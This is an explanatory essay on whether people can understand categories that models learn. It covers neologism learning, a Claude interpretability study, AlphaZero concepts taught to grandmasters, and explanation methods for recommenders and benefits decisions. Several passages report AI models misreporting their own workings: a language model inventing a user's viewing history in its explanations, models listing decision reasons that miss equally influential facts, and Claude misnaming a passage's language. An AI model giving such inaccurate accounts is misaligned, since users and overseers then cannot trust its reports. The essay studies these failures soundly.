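They also argue that the words people keep using have a useful level of detail. People have no word for the exact position of the chairs around one table because they would hardly ever use it. "Thing" conveys very little because it applies to everything. Similarly, a full list of a model's numbers is too detailed, and a record of its inputs and outputs is too coarse. A good new word would be somewhere in between, and people could combine it with other words, as they did with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

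Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even though, they concede, existing language may already be able to describe anything at length. Without the word "house", they say, we would have to repeat the description every time, and we could not build new expressions from it.

This reply shows only that new words are convenient, whereas the paper's title claims that we need them to understand a model. People can understand a category from a description if somebody can describe it. Otherwise, a new word has to get its meaning in some other way, such as from examples. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that a new word works only if the learner is able to grasp the concept.

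### Teaching a language model a new word

In *neologism learning*, researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and teach the model its meaning by example. The model has an embedding for every token (a word or part of a word). The researchers add the new word as one token and train only its embedding.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They took 700 questions and added "Give me a … answer" to each, with the new word in the gap. They paired each question with responses that had a chosen quality, such as being one sentence long, and with ordinary responses that did not. Training then looks for the embedding e that minimises

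average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where x is the question with the new word, y⁺ the response with the quality and y⁻ the ordinary one. The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more probable, both compared with y⁻ and compared with the original model.

The researchers measured how far the new word moved Gemma's answers from their usual form toward the training examples. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. With the new word, answers averaged about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap.

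They then asked Gemma what each new word meant, although its training had included no definitions. For a word trained on wrong answers, it wrote that such answers had "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a description like this, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. They did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested:

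| Quality of the training examples | Gap closed by the new word | By a longer description | By the first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

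A figure above 100% means that the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

The longer descriptions did well, but they were not entirely Gemma's own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more powerful model, wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word. Those answers could also display the quality that the word described, so Gemini could observe it directly. The researchers suspect that Gemini sometimes relied on how often Gemma wrote "like" rather than on what Gemma said about the word.

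The synonyms may be even weaker evidence of what Gemma had learned. Every new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and many of the synonyms seem to be left over from that word. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and the synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

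#### The word "lack"

One synonym worked on the models but made little sense to people. In an informal trial, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word trained on one-sentence answers, and the list included "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma named three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." The phrase also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no training on the new word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to four.

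Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. With hindsight, a person might connect "lack" with answers that leave things out, but few would have guessed its effect. A user can control the model with the word but doesn't get an explanation from it. The word worked on two models, which suggests it is more than a quirk of one network, although both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data.

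#### Did the models need new words?

People already had words for all seven qualities in the table. A further test included a quality closer to a machine concept, namely whether Gemini would find a response more probable than a reference response. With a new word for this quality, 67% of Gemma's responses had it, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. The word conveyed the concept to Gemma better than five examples did, but a person who reads it learns nothing about which responses Gemini finds probable.

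Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with ordinary English instructions in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained two words on the model Mistral 7B, "~short" for answers under 50 words and "~kidmode" for answers suitable for schoolchildren. Each word required training only 4,096 numbers. "~short" closed 95.5% of the gap, and an instruction closed 94.8%. For "~kidmode", the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. This supports the objection that existing language is often enough, at least for concepts that people already have.

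The two words did not combine well either. When Park and colleagues used them together, answers stayed fairly short, but "~kidmode" closed only 23.4% of its gap. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations, so the result may depend on the words and the training.

When asked what "~kidmode" meant, Mistral sometimes produced words that don't exist, such as "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that these words were failed attempts to write "~kidmode", which the model had hardly ever had to write in training, rather than names for the model's own concepts.

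### What a language model can put into words

A model can describe itself only as well as it can access its own workings. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines how much of a language model's internal activity can influence what it reports. The paper studies Claude models made by Anthropic, which also published the research.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds an internal direction for each token in the vocabulary. It starts by calculating

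J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the list of internal numbers at one layer, h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same or a later point in the text, and E is the average over 1,000 prompts. J shows how a small change in h usually affects what the model goes on to write. The researchers use it to find, for example, the direction that makes "rugby" more likely to appear at some point.

They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from at most 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. But when the researchers told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, the word part had most of the influence on its answer. Replacing the word part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing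 the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a case where a model uses information without drawing on the part it reports from. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so anyone who relied on its answer about the language would have predicted the next sentence wrongly.

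These results are a reason to distrust a model's account of its own categories, even a fluent one. They don't show that the other 93% consists of concepts that people lack. The basic lens has directions only for single tokens, so the 93% may include ideas that take a phrase to express. For the same reason, the lens is least likely to reveal categories that have no word.

A recommender trained only on library loans cannot produce language, so a librarian cannot ask it for a synonym for one of its categories. A language model can label the recommender's latents, but those labels are still an outside observer's description. The tokens in a semantic ID are somewhat like new words, but they combine only with one another, not with English words.

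### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and has no language. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside the program and taught some of them to four of the world's best players using only examples.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared its preferred continuation with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a vector with as few non-zero entries as possible whose dot product with the network's internal numbers was higher along the preferred continuation. For example, if the internal numbers are (2, 1) for a position in the preferred continuation and (1, 3) for a position in a worse one, the vector (1, 0) has dot products of 2 and 1 with them, so it could represent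 a reason for the choice. The researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because these were likely to involve advanced ideas.

This produced many vectors, which they filtered in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
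- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's internal numbers for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Just under 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. "Novel" here means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so some player may already have thought of it.

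The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the acknowledgements in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

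| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, the weakness allowed AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen for a long-term advantage. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Another player seems to have missed a concept about valuing space over material. This player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but rejected its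 move in another afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games could have tested this, but the study had none.

The players never saw a name for any concept. The researchers tried to describe the one with the bishop but admit that it isn't immediately clear what exactly its examples have in common. The study therefore suggests that people can learn a machine's category that is hard to put into words, but it doesn't test whether a new word would have helped them.

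### What readers and claimants lack

The grandmasters could build on years of expertise, and the researchers could generate as many examples as they needed from AlphaZero, each with a worked solution. Chess also has a clear measure of success. AlphaZero's strength gave the players good reason to believe its unfamiliar moves were worth learning.

Tom has none of this when he opens the library catalogue. He sees a few recommendations, which were not chosen to illustrate one category, and he has little reason to study them. There is no correct answer about which book he should have borrowed, so he could not tell whether a pattern he had learned was useful.

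Rosa is in a worse position because she has only one claim, and the benefits office can't show her other people's claims without revealing private information. The office could invent examples, and with enough of them she might learn to recognise which claims the model selects. But nobody should have to study a model's categories before contesting a decision.

Teaching a model's categories is more realistic for staff. A caseworker sees hundreds of claims and can find out whether the checks uncovered errors, so she can learn from examples and test what she has learned. But if the model learned from biased investigations, she could learn the same bias. AlphaZero's training had a safeguard against this because the rules of chess determine who has won.

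### A word for the Tuesday window

Suppose the librarian calls the loans in the model's Tuesday window "plim" loans. The advantage of "plim" over "picture-book" or "story-hour" is that it has no associations, so using it doesn't commit anyone to a theory about why the model groups these loans.

She can use the word to keep track of the category, for example by writing to her colleagues that the share of picture books among plim loans has fallen from 75% to 15%. She can also combine it with other words, for example to ask how many plim borrowers have no children's books on their record, or to tell the vendor to stop using plim loans in recommendations. Without the word, she would have to repeat the day and both times in every sentence.

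Tom would learn nothing from hearing that his loan was "plim" unless the librarian defined the word, which is otherwise no more informative than "loan group 17". The explanation would then come from the definition, which would still leave out story hour. A coined word would not meet the Court of Justice's demand for an intelligible explanation either.

A librarian who uses the word "plim" for loans that a model groups by time also has to decide whether the word refers to that time window or to whatever the model treats in the same way. If the retrained model groups loans on Thursday mornings instead, staff who haven't settled this may use one word for two categories. People may also keep using a word after the evidence for it is gone. In a benefits office, they might go on treating "plim claimants" as suspicious long after the authority had replaced the model.

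The Tuesday window is an easy case because a short phrase can define it. For an inscrutable category, the librarian would have to teach the word by example, as the researchers taught the grandmasters. She could show her colleagues 20 loans that the model puts in the category and 20 that it doesn't, then ask them to sort 20 new ones. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If several colleagues reached that score, the word would mean something to them, even if none of them could define it. If they did no better than chance, "plim" would only be a label for the category and wouldn't help them recognize the loans in it.

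## Explaining a result without naming the category

Tom can ask why the catalogue showed him picture books without having a word like "plim". An explanation can cover that one recommendation without naming the category behind it. Wang and colleagues, who developed RecSAE, distinguish explanations of a single result, which are meant for users, from interpretations of the whole model, which are meant for its designers. Arviv and colleagues point out that explaining only individual results leaves the meaning of the embedding space as opaque as before. Whether that matters depends on what the person wants to do with the explanation.

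### Similar cases

A long-established method shows a person other items or people that the system treats as similar. For a line such as "readers who borrowed this also borrowed", the software counts shared borrowers. Suppose 40 people borrowed a crime novel, 50 borrowed a picture book, and 15 borrowed both. Then 75 people borrowed at least one, and the books' *Jaccard similarity* is 15 / 75 = 0.2. The software ranks other titles by this figure and displays the highest-ranked ones.

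In an early experiment on such explanations, *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed 21 ways of explaining a recommendation to 78 users of the film site MovieLens and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings of the film did best, but the experiment measured persuasion. In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Bilgic and Mooney tested instead whether explanations helped people judge books accurately. The chart led people to overrate the books, while keywords, or a list of the person's own past ratings that had influenced the recommendation, helped them judge the books more accurately.

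In the loan-time example, a similar-case explanation could be "Of the 80 loans made around the same time as yours, 60 were picture books." This is faithful because the model's score is that share. It also shows Tom how strong the pattern is, and that one loan in four, like his, was not a picture book. But he can't tell what the other borrowers have in common, so he doesn't know whether he belongs with them.

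The same sort of line can be unfaithful if the recommender works in some other way. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a neural network that recommends films. They removed films from a user's history until the top recommendation dropped out of the top five. This took about 16 removals on average when they chose films by similarity to the recommended one, and about 10 when they used ACCENT, a method that estimates how much each past film influenced the model. The most similar films were therefore not the ones that mattered most. The comparison doesn't include random removals, so we can't tell how much better than chance similarity is.

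### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its share of the output. A common basis is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let v(S) be the model's average score when the inputs in the set S have this person's values and the others vary as they do in the records. Now imagine revealing the person's inputs one at a time. The Shapley value of input j is the average change in the score when we reveal j, taken over every possible order:

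φ_j = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without j,

where n is the number of inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

The loan model has two inputs, the day and the time. Suppose that 200 of the library's 1,000 loans were on Tuesdays and 120 were between 16:10 and 16:50 on any day, with 80 loans in both groups. Here are the average scores for picture books:

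| What we fix | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.15 | 0.198 |
| The day (Tuesday) | 0.12 × 0.75 + 0.88 × 0.15 | 0.222 |
| The time (16:20) | 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.15 | 0.270 |
| Both | | 0.750 |

If we reveal the time first, it adds 0.270 − 0.198 = 0.072. If we reveal it second, it adds 0.750 − 0.222 = 0.528. The average is 0.30. For the day, the two figures are 0.024 and 0.480, which average about 0.25. The two Shapley values add up to 0.552, the difference between Tom's score and the average score.

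The catalogue could therefore tell Tom "hour of loan, +0.3". This only restates his question, which was why the hour has anything to do with his reading. It is even less informative than the time window, since it doesn't say which hours count. It may also mislead him about how he would have scored at another hour. His score would have been 0.15, because the window requires both the right day and the right time, but subtracting 0.3 from 0.75 suggests 0.45.

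Splitting a joint effect between two inputs is a general problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attributing effects to whole groups can avoid this. A single figure of +0.55 for "Tuesday at 16:20" would be less misleading, but someone would first have to know that the two inputs belong together.

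Attributions are more useful to the library's developer, who learns that the model uses the time of day and can remove that input. Attributing a recommendation to the latents of matrix factorisation is no use, because rotating the axes changes what each latent contributes without changing any recommendation. Attributions for such a model have to refer to something that doesn't depend on the axes, such as the reader's past loans.

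#### What an attribution cannot tell us

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more basic limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to any method that is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average, and *linear*, meaning that an input that doesn't interact with others gets the attribution it would have alone. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, has both properties. For these methods, no rule that uses only the attribution to predict how the model would respond to a change near the person's own value can be reliably better than guessing for every model of the type in question.

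The theorem has two main conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around the person's value, and some of the comparison data must lie outside the range the person is asking about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near that value and quite differently elsewhere, as moderately sized neural networks can.

Suppose a benefits model uses only the number of weeks since a claimant moved house. Rosa scores 0.7 and the average is 0.4. Under completeness, attributions must add up to the difference between her score and the average, so the model's only input gets +0.3. That would be true if the score fell with each further week, and also if it rose until the eighth week and then fell, since both models can have an average of 0.4. Rosa therefore can't tell from "+0.3" whether claiming a week later would have helped her.

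This is a worst-case result. Attributions describe a linear model correctly, and a network trained on real data might also behave better than the theorem allows for. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of several standard datasets and examining 20 cases per dataset. When used to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, or whether small changes to it mattered much, SHAP and a related method were close to guessing. On simple tabular data, cruder methods such as measuring the slope of the output at the person's own value could do better. On images, every method they compared was close to guessing.

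The loan model has the same gap between attribution and effect, even though it isn't a neural network. The time of the loan gets an attribution of +0.3, yet Tom's score would have been the same at 16:30. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what a change would do by making it and running the model again, as many times as necessary.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* reports the result of such an experiment. It states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. If x is the person's actual data, f the model and d a measure of distance, the task is to find the x′ that minimises

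d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because producing one doesn't require examining the model's internal workings.

The two-input benefits classifier described earlier calculates 3a − m − 2, where a is the number of amendments and m is the number of weeks since the claimant moved. It selects any claim that scores above zero for a check. A claimant with four amendments who moved five weeks ago scores 5. She would have scored −1 with two amendments, or 0 if she had moved ten weeks ago, so she would have avoided the check in either case. Which change is smaller depends on d, that is, on how many weeks the designer counts as equal to one amendment.

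Suppose the office recorded the wrong date and she actually moved 11 weeks ago. The counterfactual about the move shows her which entry to correct. Once she corrects it, her score is −1 and the office drops the check. She doesn't need a name for the category or a theory of why a move should count.

If the entries are right, neither statement helps her much, because she can't undo her amendments and she learns nothing she could use to argue that moving house is a bad reason for a check. The Court of Justice has accepted that such statements may be enough in some cases, but an authority that offers only these leaves out the reason for its decision.

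A counterfactual is even less useful to Tom. "Had you borrowed at 15:30, we would not have suggested picture books" is true, and he could test it next week, but he can't change when he made the loan, and 15:30 has no bearing on what he likes to read. It isn't even the smallest change, since 16:09 would have been enough, and so would the original time on a Wednesday. A counterfactual that changes the model instead of the loan would help him more, because it gives him something to ask for: "If we ignored the time of your loan, picture books would score 0.20 for you, as they do for everyone."

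#### When the change is a list of loans

A recommender that has only a person's history needs another kind of counterfactual, the smallest set of past choices whose removal would make the recommendation disappear. These sets are often large. Cahlik and colleagues compared seven methods of finding them for films, and the methods needed between 10 and 21 removals on average. At most 7% of the successful cases involved fewer than three films. The SHAP-based method needed the most removals and failed to find a set of 50 films or fewer for 24% of users. This fits the warning that attributions are a poor guide to what would change an output.

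*Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke, 2026) re-examined LXR, one of the seven methods, and found that it produced shorter lists for less popular items. This is probably because many different past choices can lead to a bestseller being recommended, so removing a few makes little difference. LXR and similar methods find a small set of choices but not necessarily the smallest, so Varasteh and colleagues also exhaustively searched part of the possible sets to estimate how short the lists could be.

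A list of ten books can still help a reader. If eight are picture books she borrowed for a nephew, she will see at once what happened and can ask the library to ignore those loans. But if she can't see anything the ten have in common, the list won't help her understand the unnamed category they belong to.

### Text written by a language model

A language model can turn a list of titles or attributions into a sentence, or write an explanation without one. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) describes XRec, which feeds a recommender's internal representations into a language model through an adapter, a small network that converts them into a form the language model can use. XRec learns to write explanatory paragraphs derived from users' reviews. RecExplainer (2024) trains a language model to imitate a recommender's choices,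 in some versions with access to the recommender's embeddings, and then prompts it to explain those choices.

Neither kind of training rewards describing the recommender accurately. XRec learns to write like a customer reviewing a product, and customer reviews contain nothing about how a recommender ranked the product. RecExplainer may learn to make the same choices as the recommender for different reasons, just as "story hour" and "Tuesday at 16:20" implied the same recommendations until story hour moved. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes text produced after a recommendation as mainly a rationalisation when it doesn't reflect the evidence behind the choice.

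For example, a language model given Tom's record of crime novels and the title of a picture book might write that the book "has a small mystery at its heart". This could be true of the book and fit his taste, although neither the mystery nor his taste had anything to do with the recommendation.

#### Tests against what users say

Kabongo and Guigue tested six systems that write explanations, including XRec, on five categories of Amazon products. They used a language model to split each explanation into single statements and check them against the user's review of the product. XRec had the best result, with 32.9% of its statements supported for sports goods. The worst result of any system was 4.4%, for toys. Yet all six scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning (1 is a perfect match), even though the reviews did not support most of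 their statements.

An unsupported statement may still be true, since people don't mention everything they like. The test also leaves out the recommender, so an explanation could match a review perfectly and still be unfaithful. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) adds that reviews may reflect what people thought after visiting a place rather than why they chose it. It therefore compares explanations from its own system, RecPIE, with reasons consumers reported. It also checks whether RecPIE identifies the places behind a recommendation in cases where the researchers already knew them. Only the second check is about the model, and it covers four cases.

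Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, make a different demand, that explanations suit the user's preferences. In their example, someone who likes light-hearted films is recommended a prison drama, with an explanation that praises its realistic portrayal of suffering. The statement is true of the film but a strange reason to offer this person. Wang and Liu treat this as a failure of faithfulness and select evidence that fits the user's tastes before the language model writes anything. This may make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful in the sense used here. If the recommender chose the drama for its bleakness, selecting evidence by taste could hide that. "A small mystery at its heart" would meet their requirement as an explanation of Tom's picture books, but the true explanation, the time of his loan, would not.

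#### Readers who prefer the unfaithful version

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* reports how people rated explanations with different amounts of true information. The recommender finds a path from a film the user has watched to a new one, for instance from *Interstellar* to *Dark Water* because both are listed as dramas. A language model then wrote explanations from the path, from the user's viewing history or from neither. Each of the 216 participants saw eight explanations of one type and rated them from 1 to 5 on six statements:

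| Viewing history | Recommender's path | Other instructions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Write for a lay user, aim for transparency | 3.63 |
| Yes | No | Write for a lay user, aim for transparency | 3.57 |
| Yes | No | Write for a lay user | 3.49 |
| Yes | No | None | 3.49 |
| No | Yes | None | 3.12 |

The only explanations with information about the recommender ranked last. The language model that wrote the explanations ranked first had no facts about the user or the recommender, and the researchers found that it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Across all five types, people agreed most with the statement that the explanation would help them notice wrong recommendations.

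Two features of the design may have exaggerated the result. Participants judged recommendations made for other people, so they would have struggled to recognise an invented history. The path explanations were also the shortest, at about 28 words, and people tended to rate longer explanations higher, so a longer text based on the path might have been rated higher. The experiment still shows that a good rating is no evidence that an explanation is true.

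#### Changing the facts to check the reasons

If a language model makes the recommendation itself, researchers can test its stated reasons by changing the facts it cites. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, gave models 100 invented client profiles with 18 facts each, such as age and financial goals. The models chose one of 13 financial advisers for each client and named the three facts that had influenced the choice most. The researchers then measured two things for each fact, with three trials of each:

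- **Necessity:** how often the choice changed when they replaced that fact with a very different one.
- **Sufficiency:** how often the choice stayed the same when they kept that fact and hid the other 17.

In a test of eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the order in which a model listed its three facts correlated only weakly with their measured necessity (0.35) and sufficiency (0.35), where 1 would be perfect agreement. In about 58% of cases on either measure, at least one fact the model left out scored higher than the weakest fact it listed. More reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5.4's rate of such omissions on the sufficiency measure from 76% to 40%.

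The 58% figure overstates the problem because the test compares the highest-scoring of up to 15 unmentioned facts with the lowest-scoring of three mentioned ones. With three trials per fact, some of the unmentioned facts may also score high by luck. On average, the three mentioned facts were slightly more necessary than the three strongest unmentioned ones (0.58 against 0.56). The stated reasons are therefore informative, but a client who read them would often miss a fact that mattered just as much.

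Cahlik and colleagues tried to base the language model's explanations on the films that affected a recommendation. They gave it only the years and genres of up to 20 films from the user's history whose removal would change the recommendation, and of up to 20 others from that history. The language model then wrote a summary such as "because you watched comedy and drama films from 1990s". A separate classifier, trained on human judgements, checked how many of the films that mattered fitted the summary. The average share ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the combination of method and language model. The share for the rest of the history was only 7 to 22 percentage points lower. One well-written summary, about comedies from the 1980s and 1990s, fitted the films that didn't matter better than those that did.

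The paper concludes that the summaries stay grounded in the counterfactuals. That seems generous, since even the best combination described only about half of the films. Part of the problem may be that the films had no short description in terms of year and genre. If so, the language model had to describe an unnamed category in familiar words that didn't fit it.

Another approach is to use the same text to make a decision and to explain it. NPRec, the recommender presented in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias*, does this with written guidelines for choosing items. This ties the explanation more closely to the decision, though a researcher would still have to change a guideline and see whether the recommendation changed too.

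### Simple models in place of opaque ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that authorities should use models people can understand from the start for important decisions, rather than try to explain opaque ones. She argues that any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it and could be used in its place.

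Rudin also disputes that such models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful and well organised, many models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short rule did about as well on data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

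The evidence on whether simple recommenders are accurate enough is mixed. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, could reproduce only seven of 18 published neural recommenders, and simpler methods often beat six of the seven. Some of these simpler methods recommend whatever similar readers chose, so an explanation that cites similar cases would be faithful. But Wang and colleagues describe an earlier recommender that lost accuracy by sorting people into readable clusters of taste, and had to combine at least three models to compensate. Concept bottleneck models matched a standard network on X-rays, where experts had already listed the relevant concepts, but not on birds. A simple model seems most likely to be accurate enough when people already know which inputs matter.

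But a readable rule can use a category that makes no sense to people. Tom's time window and Rosa's three conditions are easy to follow, but neither makes sense as a reason.

Rudin has a partial answer, because her definition of an interpretable model includes models that respect what people know about the subject. A designer might require, for instance, that a further offence never lowers the predicted risk. A library could similarly decide that recommendations should not depend on the time of day. This could make the model less accurate. Suppose it has to predict whether each loan was a picture book. With the time window, it is correct for 60 of the 80 loans inside the window and 780 of the 920 outside, or 84% in total. Without the time, its best option would be to predict "no" for every loan, which would be correct for 80% of them.

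Staff can see that they have this choice because the rule is readable. In a large network, they might never have found the window. They still need to know about story hour to choose well. If most people who borrow on Tuesday afternoons are parents who like the suggestions, the library may reasonably keep the window and let Tom switch it off.
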